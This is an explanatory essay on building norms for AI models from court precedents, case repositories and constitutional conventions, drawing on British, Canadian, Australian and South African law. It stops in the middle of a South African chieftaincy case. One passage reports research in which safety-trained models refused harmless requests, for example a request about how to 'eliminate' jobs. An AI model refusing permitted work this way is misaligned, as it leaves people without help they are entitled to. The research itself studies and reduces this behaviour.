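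The UK Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019). The power to prorogue is a prerogative power, one that the common law leaves to the Crown, so no statute set its limits. The judges relied on two principles that earlier courts had recognised, parliamentary sovereignty and the accountability of ministers to Parliament. They concluded that the power must have a limit, because otherwise a government could prorogue Parliament for as long as it liked and so stop it from making law or questioning ministers.

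The court found that limit by borrowing from the tribunal fees case, in which judges had required a justification for any use of a statutory power that impeded a constitutional principle. The court now required one for a prorogation that stopped Parliament from doing its work. The prorogation in this case took up five of the eight weeks before Britain's departure. The government said it needed to prepare a new legislative programme, but John Major, a former prime minister, gave evidence that this typically took four to six days. The government's documents gave no reason for taking five weeks. All eleven judges held that the advice was unlawful and that Parliament had not been prorogued.

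The two principles were old, but no earlier court had used them to limit a prorogation. Critics objected that the judges had made new law and presented it as a discovery. Dworkin would have seen nothing improper in the judges' approach, since on his account judges discover what the law already is by finding the best justification for past decisions. A drafter should be more careful than either side, because a principle stated broadly enough can support almost any result.

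### From decisions to a stated value

These judgments suggest a procedure that a drafter can follow, with access to the courts as the worked example.

She first collects court decisions, including ones that officials won. BAILII, a free online library of judgments, has a table that briefly describes leading constitutional cases, including one on the common law's prohibition of torture. The table is a reasonable place to start, but famous cases are a poor sample of all the cases on a subject.

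Next she identifies the interest that the judges protected, which may differ from the one they name as their starting point. Lord Steyn started from freedom of expression when he considered whether the policy in *Simms* was lawful, but he also said that a prisoner could not insist on an interview to join a debate about the economy. This case was different because the two men were trying to get their convictions reviewed, so the decision is as much about access to justice as about speech.

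She then compares the reasons that were enough to restrict the interest with those that were not.

| Reason for restricting access to a court | Did the judges accept it? |
|---|---|
| A statute that clearly stops vexatious litigants from suing | Yes, but they would not stretch it to cover criminal proceedings |
| Checking that a prisoner's letter to a solicitor is genuine | Yes, for the minimum check needed |
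| Making users pay towards the cost of the courts | Yes in principle, but not through fees that keep people out |
| Completing an internal prison inquiry first | No |
| Keeping order in prison, with no evidence of disorder | No |

The fourth step is to state the value as narrowly as possible while still explaining all these results. A suitable version is that officials may not effectively prevent people from bringing a genuine claim, or hinder them more than a good reason requires, unless Parliament has clearly allowed it. This covers the decisions without committing a model to views that no judge expressed. "Justice" is too broad because it could be used to condemn any court fee, while "Employment tribunals must not charge £390" is too narrow to explain the prisoners' cases.

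Finally, she looks for cases that contradict the statement. If she finds one, she has to narrow the statement or explain why later judges rejected the decision.

### Australia's official list

Australia's government asked for something close to a list of common-law rights. In May 2014 the attorney-general, George Brandis, told the Australian Law Reform Commission to find federal laws that encroached on traditional rights and freedoms, and to examine whether they were justified. The commission responded with *Traditional Rights and Freedoms* (Report 129, 2016).

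The inquiry covered nineteen rights, including freedom of speech, religion, movement and association, as well as property rights, fair trial, the confidentiality of legal advice, and access to the courts. The commission first published an interim report for public comment. That report discussed where each right came from, the reasons for it, and how far the constitution, the courts' methods of interpretation and international law protected it. It also surveyed the federal laws that limited each right.

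The survey of exceptions may be more useful than the list itself to someone writing a specification. A sentence about freedom of movement gives a model little help without the exceptions for quarantine, bail and passport controls. The commission put many such limits beside the rights they restrict, which is the comparison the third step requires.

However, a minister, Brandis, chose the nineteen rights, not the commission. His terms of reference named them and, in the commission's words, "set out and limit the scope" of the inquiry. Privacy was not on the list. The commission also did not give a final verdict on every law it surveyed. When it released the report, it described a range of laws that might warrant further consideration or review. Rosalind Croucher, its president at the time, wrote that the inquiry was a chance to explore what the common law contributes to protecting rights, and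 the inquiry is good evidence of that contribution.

### What the law reports leave out

Privacy also shows how the method can go wrong in Britain, because a drafter trying to state the value behind *Entick* could choose either privacy or property. An article in the London Review of Books, *Entick v. Carrington*, describes the search as an invasion of Entick's privacy, and the judges remarked that papers can be a man's dearest property. But a fuller report of the judgment, which the archive of Lincoln's Inn quotes, gives more support to property as such. In it, Lord Camden, the chief justice, says that people entered society to secure their property. Both readings fit the result, because the messengers entered Entick's house and read his papers.

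In *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), James Malone, an antique dealer, argued that the police could not lawfully listen to his telephone calls without a statute authorising it. He had learned of the tapping while on trial for handling stolen goods. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found no trespass, because the Post Office had tapped the line without entering Malone's property. He also found no common-law right to hold a telephone conversation in private. The police needed no statute to authorise the tapping, because no law forbade it. Entick had won because the law books gave the state no power to act as it did, but Malone lost because he needed a right that was also missing from them.

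A drafter in 1980 would have had to follow *Malone* and leave the privacy of telephone calls off her list. Yet Megarry himself thought the subject badly needed legislation. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in the same dispute, and Parliament passed a statute on interception the following year. The common law had lacked such a right more because of the kinds of intrusion that earlier judges had dealt with than because of what people in Britain valued.

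Judges also see only the disputes that someone brings to them. In *Entick*, they had to explain why nobody had challenged these warrants in the decades since 1688. They supposed that the people searched had been too guilty or too poor to fight a secretary of state. The tribunal fees would have distorted the record in a similar way. They deterred small claims most, so the low-paid workers who bring such claims would have set fewer precedents. A drafter who treats a long absence of challenges in the law reports as consent may therefore be mistaking people's inability to afford a lawyer for agreement.

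Parliament can override even a right that judges have clearly recognised. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords held that the Crown owed compensation to companies whose oil installations British forces had destroyed in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament reversed the result with the War Damage Act 1965, which applied to past events as well as future ones. The judges in the prorogation case nevertheless cited *Burmah Oil* in 2019 as an example of a constitutional principle. Both the judgment and the act are evidence of the society's values, and someone who read only the judgment would overstate how well property is protected. The judgment shows that officials need a reason to take property without paying for it, but the act shows that Parliament thought the cost of a war was reason enough.

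### Growth by small steps

Defenders of the common law regard its slow growth as a strength. In *Was Entick v Carrington a landmark?*, Timothy Endicott credits Lord Camden with devising a new way of controlling public power while disclaiming any power to legislate. Because judges move in small steps and give reasons, others can see what they have done and correct it. Judges can also apply an old right to a threat that nobody had foreseen, while a written list stays fixed to the views its writers held when they finished it. For example, judges can apply a right from Magna Carta to employment tribunals, which did not exist when it was written.

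This defence works well for UNISON, where an earlier decision supported every step. *Elgizouli v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020) was a harder test. The United States wanted British evidence to prosecute El Shafee Elsheikh, whom it accused of belonging to an Islamic State group that murdered hostages in Syria. The home secretary agreed to supply it without asking for an assurance that Elsheikh would not face execution. Elsheikh's mother, Maha Elgizouli, challenged that decision in court.

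Britain had abolished the death penalty, and an act of 2003 prevented ministers from extraditing anyone who could face it without an assurance that they would not be executed. But no statute dealt specifically with sending evidence that might lead to an execution abroad. Lord Kerr thought the common law had developed far enough to forbid sending it. He drew on the ban on cruel and unusual punishments in the Bill of Rights of 1689, and on the growing rejection of the death penalty in Britain and elsewhere. The majority of the Supreme Court thought this too large a step. Lord Reed argued that judges should build gradually on established principles, to keep the law predictable and to leave major changes to Parliament. Elgizouli still won, because all the judges agreed that the transfer had breached the Data Protection Act 2018.

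The majority's caution is a good answer to the complaint that judges read their own morality into the law, but it is less help to a drafter who needs to know what the law protects now. Seven experienced judges with the same materials disagreed about how far the law had moved, and she is unlikely to do better by reading more cases. She can, however, record the disagreement. The statutes are strong evidence that Britain rejects executions on its own soil. Only a minority of the judges held that, on the common law alone, this commitment also forbids helping another country to carry one out, and a model that presented their view as settled would mislead its users.

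### The decisions and the notice

If the invented benefits office were in a country whose case law matched Britain's, the decisions would strongly support a claimant's access to an appeal. They also show that an obstacle can be unlawful even if it leaves the right formally intact, as the tribunal fees did. In an earlier case that Lord Reed cited, asylum seekers lost their benefits if they appealed. The Court of Appeal held that rule unlawful because it would drive some people with genuine claims to give up.

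The official's notice is different because claimants can still appeal on the same terms as before. The office could also point out that the Supreme Court accepted deterring frivolous cases as a legitimate aim. But Lord Reed judged the fees by their likely effect on how people behave, and claimants who read that appeals are costly and rarely succeed may well decide not to appeal. If appeals dropped sharply after the letters went out, and the remaining ones succeeded no more often than before, the notice would be putting off people with good cases as well as bad ones.

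These decisions concerned obstacles to appealing, and none involved a truthful letter that discouraged it. To condemn the notice, a judge would have to extend them to cover persuasion. Judges might do so readily, or they might divide over it, as they did in *Elgizouli*. The drafter can record access to an appeal as a well-supported value and freedom from official discouragement as unsettled. Officials may already consider such letters improper, but if they have never sent one, nobody has had one to challenge in court.

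## Building model norms from precedents

No court has ruled on a truthful letter that discourages people from appealing, and someone drafting a model's norms can't wait for a case to be brought. She can write down situations the model is likely to face, ask people to decide each one, and have the model follow their decisions in similar situations. The people who decide don't have to agree on a rule first, or even have the same reasons.

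A case repository is a set of example situations with judgments on how a model should respond to each. A developer can train a model on the cases, or have software find the relevant ones and show them to the model when a new request arrives. Either way, someone must determine when an old decision applies to a new situation, a problem lawyers also face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, courts follow a precedent when the new case is the same as the old one, and reason by analogy when it is only similar. Philosophers still disagree about what makes two cases the same or similar, and about why the earlier decision should count.

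### Collecting the cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build a repository of cases and tried parts of the method on legal advice. They started with 33 seed cases, each a question that someone might ask an AI system. Many came from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The company has millions of users across the United States. Its games are free, and it makes money from in-game purchases, advertisements and the sale of users' data.

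In August 2023, the researchers held six online workshops, each with three or four of 20 legal experts, who were lawyers from the United States and Britain and two American law students. The experts considered five kinds of reply to each question: a warning that it may break the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites relevant facts, and a request for more information. The researchers asked which replies would be appropriate for a member of the public, and what the choice depended on. For the game company, the experts wanted to know where it operated, whether children played its games, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

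The researchers then used these considerations to generate more cases. They gave GPT-4 a seed case, one consideration and the number of variations to write. In one version of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data. In a second they collect it but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Since little else changes, people who judge the three versions differently are probably responding to what the advertisers do.

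In the last step, members of the public, recruited as paid online workers, would rate each kind of reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm other people who asked the same question. They could also correct the variations if GPT-4 had added details that made no sense. Feng and colleagues presented this as a proposal with preliminary examples and had not decided how many ratings would be enough.

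This division of labour is sensible, because lawyers know which facts change someone's legal position, while the public should have a say in which risks are acceptable. But a rating, unlike a court's judgment, doesn't include a reason. A repository of ratings shows that people thought a reply inappropriate, but readers have to guess why.

### Making past decisions binding

Two of the same researchers, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions guide new ones better than written guidelines do. Their procedure has three steps:

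1. **Retrieval.** Software turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the fifteen past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Selection.** A person or a language model looks at each of the fifteen and marks it as a precedent, or as different in some way that matters.
3. **Synthesis.** The software adopts the most common decision among the marked precedents. If there is a tie, the closest case breaks it.

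The precedents are binding because the person or model only chooses which ones apply, and never decides the new case directly.

Chen and Zhang tried this on five groups. Three were Reddit communities, from which they recruited 35 people to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. The correct answer was whatever the moderators had done. The other two groups, 60 people in all, came from an online research platform and rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and the other had been targets. Here the correct answer was the average rating from earlier raters with the same experience, rounded to a whole number.

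For comparison, some participants worked from written guidelines instead of precedents, either the community's published rules or the instructions for toxicity raters. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, also did the task with precedents and with guidelines. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents over guidelines.

| Group | Gain with people | Gain with the language model |
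|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus, on the science of COVID-19 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games, on video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole, on personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Accuracy rose in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points with people and by 20.8 to 32.9 with the language model. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole was the exception because its moderators tended to leave doubtful comments up, even when they suspected that a story was invented. Precedents help people resolve ambiguity, so they would help less in a community that tolerates it.

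The participants who used precedents also decided each new case freely. In the four groups where precedents improved accuracy, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who used the guidelines. Accuracy in those groups rose only when the precedents determined the decision. The opposite happened in r/AmItheAsshole, where the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with the guidelines.

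Chen and Zhang also recalculated the results as if the software had retrieved fewer cases. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one group and five for another, but for r/Games it was still rising at ten. Results were erratic with one or three cases, probably because a single misleading case could decide the outcome. A developer who doesn't already know the right answers can't tell where accuracy levels off, so it is safer to retrieve too many cases than too few.

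The samples were small, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments. The test also favoured precedents, because it counted an answer as correct when it matched what moderators or raters had decided before, and a procedure that copies past decisions ought to do well at that. Still, the result is encouraging for a society that has never written down its values, because the moderators' decisions contained information about their communities' standards that the published rules left out.

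### What a decision commits later ones to

Counting votes among similar cases gives an answer but leaves out the reasons for the earlier decisions. The philosopher John Horty developed a more exact account, called the reason model, from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond.

It describes a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A decision names the winning side and the reason it won, meaning the factor or factors that the decision-maker relied on. By deciding this way, the decision-maker ranks that reason above all the losing side's factors put together. In symbols, if U is the winning reason and V is the set of losing factors, the decision establishes

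U′ > V′ for every U′ that contains U and every V′ contained in V

where U′ includes only factors that favour the winning side. Adding factors to a winning reason can't weaken it, and taking factors away from the losing side can't strengthen that side. The case base, which is the set of all decided cases, is consistent as long as its decisions never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. A new decision is permissible if the case base is still consistent after someone adds it.

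Suppose that a panel in the same country as the invented benefits office has already decided two cases about official letters. Two factors favour sending a letter as written: everything in it is true (T), and the office has a backlog (B). Two favour changing it: its purpose is to discourage appeals (D), and it doesn't explain how to appeal (O).

| Letter | For sending | For changing | Decision | Ranking |
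|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a market-stall licence | T | O | Change it, because of O | O > T |
| Parking fine | T, B | D | Send it, because of B | B > D |
| Benefits notice | T, B | D, O | Not yet decided | |

The panel can't now order a change to the benefits notice simply because it discourages appeals. Doing so would rank D above T and B together, and therefore above B alone. The parking decision ranked B above D. The panel also can't approve the notice simply because it is true, since ranking T above O would contradict the licence decision.

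No earlier decision settled whether a backlog outweighs a notice's failure to explain how to appeal. The panel can therefore order a change because of the omission or approve the notice because of the backlog. The two precedents allow either outcome, but they rule out two ways of justifying it.

Suppose the panel orders the change because of O. The official adds the deadline and the steps for appealing, so O no longer applies and the remaining factors are exactly those of the parking letter. The panel then has to approve the new version, even though it includes the discouraging facts.

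A claimant might object that a parking fine is very different from losing the money she lives on. If the panel recognises that difference as another factor, L, it can order a change because of D and L together without contradicting the parking decision, which ranked the backlog above D alone. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. The drafter can use the reason model to work out what follows once L is listed, but not to discover that L belongs on the list. The expert workshops that Feng and colleagues held were a way of finding such factors.

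Horty also described a weaker account, the result model, which ignores reasons. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that, under this model, a precedent forces the same outcome only if every difference makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won. Suppose the licence letter had also been meant to discourage appeals, but the panel had relied only on the omission. The result model doesn't settle the case of a later letter that is true and omits the steps by accident, because that letter has less against it. The reason model does settle it, because the panel ranked the omission above truth. A repository of ratings without reasons can support only the result model, so it is worth asking raters for their reasons.

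The reason model suits a society without agreed rules because it combines the judgments of people who would rank reasons differently. Each decision-maker accepts what earlier ones settled and decides something they left open. But the result depends on the order of the cases. If the benefits notice had come first and the panel had changed it because it discouraged appeals, the parking letter would have had to change too.

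Somebody still has to read each case and identify its factors. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) gave that job to a language model. They used invented credit card applications with up to ten factors, such as a short credit history or a stable job. The model checked which factors of a new application also appeared in each old one, and a formal procedure, different from Horty's, then worked out the decision. They compared this two-step method with putting all the cases into one prompt and asking the model to decide. The single prompt did better when the new application had few factors, and the two-step method did better when it had many. An answer counted as right if it matched what the formal procedure would have produced from a perfect reading of the cases, so the experiment did not test whether the decisions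 were fair.

### Judges, models and what rules supply

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares precedent to training data. A judge looks for patterns in past decisions and extends them to the case in front of her, much as a model extends patterns from its training data to a new prompt.

Comparing training data to legal precedent is useful but makes the two sound more alike than they are. A precedent can bind a judge who disagrees with it, and she can name the precedents she followed, whereas training data makes some answers more likely than others, and usually nobody can say which documents produced a particular answer. A case repository makes a model's answers easier to trace to precedents, as a judge's are, because it contains a limited number of decisions that people can read, and the developer can record which ones the model used.

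Caputo also argues that rules and cases depend on each other. A rule gets much of its meaning from the cases in which people have applied it. A case contains far more detail than anyone needs, and people can only tell which details are relevant by using a rule or principle. In the invented parking example, a particular department sent the letter to motorists on a certain day. The next panel can't tell from the decision alone that it should ignore the day and pay attention to the backlog. Reasoning by analogy therefore needs principles that come from outside the cases. Caputo notes that Sunstein, a leading defender of analogy in law, came to accept this.

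Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, suggests using cases to find out what people mean by a principle. Someone who chose "fairness" would read examples, written by a language model, of how it might apply in different circumstances, and mark the ones that matched what they meant. Researchers could then look for people who chose different principles but decided the same examples the same way. This would let the public decide what a rule means, whereas the repository method relies on experts to vary the cases.

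Caputo also describes several unsolved problems. A language model may write mostly typical examples, while people need help with the unusual ones. Some disagreements are about values themselves, and no collection of examples will settle them. Courts have rules for deciding which decisions count as precedents, how much weight each carries, and which prevail when they conflict. A collection of cases doesn't include such rules, so somebody has to make these choices.

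### Cases against rules in recent models

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two small open models to reason about whether a request was safe. In one version, the training examples cited a detailed code of safety rules covering twelve kinds of harm. In the other, the examples used a very short instruction and illustrative cases. The models trained with cases gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think that detailed rules led models to match words instead of considering the situation. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "eliminate" jobs at a company because the verb sounds violent.

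Both versions still refused harmless requests more often than the untrained models did. The researchers corrected this with reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for giving a reason when it refused and penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The final models answered 89 and 91 per cent of the harmless test requests, slightly more than before any of this training. However, the researchers thought a model should refuse every one of the training requests. The models therefore learned from these cases to apply a judgment that the researchers had already made, whereas a drafter may be using cases to find out what the judgment should be.

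A later experiment with newer models gives less support for using cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 refund, warranty and similar requests under nine paraphrased policies, including those of Airbnb and Apple. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed it each one beside three near-copies with recorded decisions. When they changed only those decisions from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. When they told it that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria should decide, the effect fell to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Three larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not clearly do so.

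Yet all six Claude and GPT models reacted to the facts of the past cases, even when Yao and colleagues removed the decisions. Unexpectedly, strong past claims made them less likely to approve the new one, by 13 to 41 points. DeepSeek's handling of one Airbnb request shows how this can happen. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts with no past cases. It approved all six times when shown three weak claims, including one from guests who had left the tap running for an hour. When shown three strong claims, including one about a rental with no water at all, it never approved the refund and described the guest's problem as a minor inconvenience.

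Teaching a value through its worst violations may backfire. A repository full of cases in which offices lied about deadlines might make a model more tolerant of a notice that is merely discouraging.

Correctly decided cases can also make a model's judgments worse. When Yao and colleagues used a keyword search to pick past cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human annotators 20 and 15 points less often than they did without any. These results seem to conflict with Chen and Zhang's, but Chen and Zhang measured whether an answer matched a community's past decisions, while Yao and colleagues' annotators judged each request from the written policy alone. A capable model with a clear policy may not need precedents, and a similar case can distract it. Precedents are more useful where the written rules leave out much of what people care about.

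### Signs that the cases are failing

**Unrepresentative seed cases.** A case repository covers the problems of the people who supplied its first questions. Reddit users, for example, supplied many of the seed cases for legal advice. If the hypothetical benefits office took its seeds from its assistant's records, it would get many requests from officials and none from claimants. Machine-written variations don't fill that gap, because they only change the details of existing seeds. A developer should suspect this problem when the closest stored case differs greatly from a new request, or when reviewers mark none of the retrieved cases as a precedent. Chen and Zhang's procedure would still adopt the nearest case's decision, but it would be better to refer such requests to a person.

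**Superficial similarity.** Two letters can use nearly the same words and differ in the one respect that matters. Models are also poor at separating a norm from the habits that surround it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in a simulated debating community with invented norms about who could take part. The models failed to learn the norms from interaction. When community members also had meaningless quirks, the models copied these along with the rules, even when the researchers penalised them for it. A developer can test for this failure by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the department, and checking whether the answer changes. It is equally useful to change a detail that should matter and check that the answer changes with it.

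**Inherited injustice.** A model that follows past decisions faithfully will also follow the unfair ones. When Yao and colleagues reversed every decision in the store that the search drew on, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 points towards the reversed decisions, and it moved 16 points even after they removed all near-copies of the request. Developers can run the same test before release. If a model changes its answer when only the stored decisions change, it will repeat the mistakes of whoever made them. The test can't show that the stored decisions are just, and a model that ignores them may still be unfair for other reasons. Developers should also check whether people with similar claims get different answers because of their accent, address or spelling.

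**Conflicting lines of cases.** *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example from trade secret disputes in which the defendant wins a case even though the facts favour the plaintiff more strongly than in an earlier case that the plaintiff won. The two decisions then require opposite outcomes in a third case. A majority vote hides this conflict, although a nearly even vote hints at it. The reason model shows the conflict as a pair of opposite rankings.

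Courts resolve many conflicts between precedents by the rank of the court and the date of the decision. According to *When Precedents Clash* (2024), later judges can discard a decision that overlooked a binding precedent from a higher court. Raters have no such hierarchy unless the developer creates one. If two groups of citizens have decided similar cases differently, the disagreement may be real, and discarding one group's decisions would hide it.

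Someone who loses in court can usually ask a higher court to review the decision. Most cases in a repository are hypothetical, so no one loses them or has a reason to object. Chen and Zhang's procedure treats past decisions as reliable and includes no step for overturning one. If no one has revised an entry after the model has been in use for months, the most likely explanation is that nobody can challenge the entries.

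Keeping a record of the precedents behind each answer would help, and Chen and Zhang's selection step already produces one. But the people affected need to see that record, and someone needs the authority to act on their objections. In the invented example, the claimant would have to find out that a decision about parking fines had shaped her letter before she could argue that losing her income is different.

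## Learning norms from custom and practice

Since 1868, British governments that clearly lose an election have resigned at once, and politicians would be outraged if one refused, although no court or panel ever ruled that they must. Officials, professions and whole communities follow many rules like this, and a drafter who reads only recorded decisions will miss them. But she can't just copy what people usually do, because much of it is only habit. She also has to decide whose account of the practice to believe.

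### Jennings's three questions

The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed three questions for deciding whether a political practice has become a convention: what are the precedents, did the people involved believe that a rule bound them, and is there a reason for the rule? Forsey's *The Courts and The Conventions of The Constitution* quotes Jennings's view that a single precedent with a good reason may be enough, while a long string of precedents proves nothing unless the people involved thought they were bound. Jennings thought the same was true of customary law, the rules that bind a community because its members follow them and regard them as obligatory. His second question is about what Hart called the internal point of view, but only that of the people who take part in the practice.

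The third question matters because it shows how far a rule extends. Before 1868, a government that did badly in an election stayed in office until the new House of Commons met and voted it out. Members belonged to parties only loosely, so nobody could be sure of the result until they voted. Then the Reform Act of 1867 greatly enlarged the electorate, and people began to vote for parties more than for individuals. When the Liberals won a clear majority in 1868, Benjamin Disraeli saw no point in waiting and resigned. William Gladstone reluctantly did the same in 1874. But after the election of 1885, Irish members held the balance of power and nobody knew how they would vote, so Lord Salisbury returned to the old practice and waited for the new House to defeat him. A model that had learned only "a defeated government resigns at once" would give the wrong answer when no party has a majority.

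Conventions can also lapse without anyone repealing them. According to Forsey, Canadian prime ministers once had to include an Irish Catholic in the cabinet, and the requirement almost stopped John A. Macdonald from forming the country's first government. It disappeared when Irish Catholics stopped being a separate political force.

### Two courts and two conventions

Courts rarely examine the evidence for a convention, but the Supreme Court of Canada did so in *Constitutional Amendment References 1981* (1981). The federal government wanted the British Parliament to amend Canada's constitution one last time, adding a charter of rights and a procedure for making future amendments in Canada. Eight of the ten provinces objected. Seven of the nine judges held that the law did not require the provinces' consent, but six held that a convention required it.

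Those six judges used Jennings's questions. As precedents, they cited five earlier amendments that had directly affected the provinces' powers to make law. Every affected province had agreed each time, and no such amendment had gone ahead over a province's objection. As evidence that governments felt bound, the judges relied on a federal policy paper of 1965, which listed agreement with the provinces among the accepted principles of amendment. The reason for the rule was federalism, since provinces would have little independence if the federal government could change their powers on its own.

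The evidence did not show how many provinces had to agree, so the majority said only that the convention required "a substantial degree" of provincial consent. The three dissenting judges took the question to be whether every province had to agree, and found no convention requiring that. Both groups could be right, because they were answering different questions. A drafter can follow the majority by stating a norm only as precisely as the practice supports.

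The ruling didn't legally prevent the prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, from going ahead, but he returned to negotiations and in November 1981 reached an agreement with every province except Quebec. Quebec then asked the courts whether it had a veto by convention. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that it did not. Quebec had precedents and a reason, but it failed on the second of Jennings's questions because it couldn't show that the other governments had ever accepted a veto.

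British judges went less far in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017). By eight votes to three, they held that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start Britain's departure from the European Union. The Scottish and Welsh governments also relied on the Sewel convention, under which Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. Parliament had written that convention into the Scotland Act 2016, but the Solicitors Journal's *Triggering article 50* explains that this recognised the convention without making it a legal requirement. The judgment describes judges as "neither the parents nor the guardians" of conventions, and all eleven judges agreed that the devolved legislatures had no legal veto.

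Neither court enforced a convention, but the Canadian judges decided what theirs required, while the British judges left even that to politicians. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference* quotes the Canadian court's formula: "Constitutional convention plus constitutional law equal the total constitution of the country." A model asked in 1981 whether Trudeau could go ahead without the provinces should have said that he could legally, but that he would be breaking a rule Canadian governments had treated as binding. An answer that covered only the law would have misled the person asking, even though it was accurate.

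### The Cabinet Manual

In 2011 the British government published the Cabinet Manual, a guide to the laws, conventions and rules that govern its own work. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Revision of the Cabinet Manual* (2021) describes it as a work of reference that records rules but is not their source. The manual has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

British officials had taken part of the idea for a cabinet manual from New Zealand, which already had one. They published a draft chapter on elections in February 2010, three months before an election in which no party won a majority. The Institute for Government's *Why fears the Cabinet Manual is a step towards a written constitution* credits the draft with giving journalists and financial markets a clear account of what would happen next.

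A written text can affect behaviour even without legal force. Gus O'Donnell, who was cabinet secretary (Britain's most senior civil servant) when the Manual came out, told the Lords committee that it puts the cabinet secretary in a strong position to warn a prime minister that a plan departs from the text and may cause controversy. Parliament can also judge ministers against it. But Simon Case, a later cabinet secretary, admitted that the Manual came up in conversation less often than the codes of conduct for ministers and civil servants.

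Writing a practice down can also change it. The House of Commons' Political and Constitutional Reform Committee (2011) warned that it was not always possible to put conventions into definite terms "without taking sides", and it wanted the Cabinet Manual to make clear where a rule was uncertain or disputed. A government also has an obvious interest in describing the limits on its own power in its favour. Democratic Audit's *The Cabinet Manual is constitutionally problematic* (2014) objected that the executive had drafted the Manual and made the final decisions, although it did consult the public.

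Governments may follow a convention inconsistently even after it is recorded, as they have with the Manual's entry on military action. In 2011 the government acknowledged a convention that the Commons should be able to debate military action before it begins, except in an emergency. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* reports that this then went into the Manual. In 2013 the Commons rejected intervention in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. Strong, in *Does Parliament decide on war?*, recalls that many observers, including himself, thought a new convention had emerged. But Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer did the same in Yemen. BFPG's *Government Foreign Policy Must Reckon with an Increasingly Muscular Parliament* counts almost as many departures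 from the convention as cases of ministers following it.

Hansard's *Military Interventions Overseas Debate* (2024) records a minister answering a complaint about the convention by quoting the Manual's exception for emergencies. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK war powers convention now devoid of content* argues that ministers now endorse the rule without following it. Critics could quote the written text, but ministers could also use the exception it contained. It is hard to know whether Sunak would have held a vote if nobody had written the exception down.

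The Manual also went out of date. In June 2026 Starmer (2026) announced its first update, admitting that its account of elections, devolution and relations with the European Union was no longer accurate. A minister promised the Lords that "We are not changing precedent" (Hansard, 2026). The government would consult two parliamentary committees but not seek Parliament's approval. In *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB*, Romeo (2026) said she planned to send the committees a draft in the autumn and publish the new edition in early 2027.

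Some people want the new edition to do more than record practice. Markson (2026), in *Cabinet Manual update 'should codify' process for mid-term prime minister switches*, reports that Case wants it to cover changes of prime minister between elections. Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, went further in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The UK's constitutional safeguards* (2026), where he wanted the text to clarify the roles of the prime minister, the cabinet, Parliament and the judges. O'Donnell and another former cabinet secretary had told the committee in 2021 that the Manual should set out what good government requires, not just what governments currently do. That may be a good idea, but the Manual would then prescribe practice as well as describe it. A drafter who trains a model on such a text should know which sentences are descriptions and which are prescriptions,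 who wrote them and when.

### Who speaks for a community

The Manual was at least written by members of the institution it describes. Judges and researchers who record customary law often come from outside the community, and have to decide whose account to accept.

South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, subject to the bill of rights. Its judges distinguish "living" customary law, which people follow now, from the official version in old codes and textbooks. *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008) was a dispute over who should be chief of the Valoyi community in Limpopo. An earlier chief had died in 1968, leaving a daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana, but no son. Only men could inherit the position, so it went to his brother. In the 1990s the royal family and the community's traditional authority resolved that Shilubana should be the next chief, since the new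 constitution treated men and women as equals. When her uncle died in 2001, his son Sidwell Nwamitwa claimed the position.

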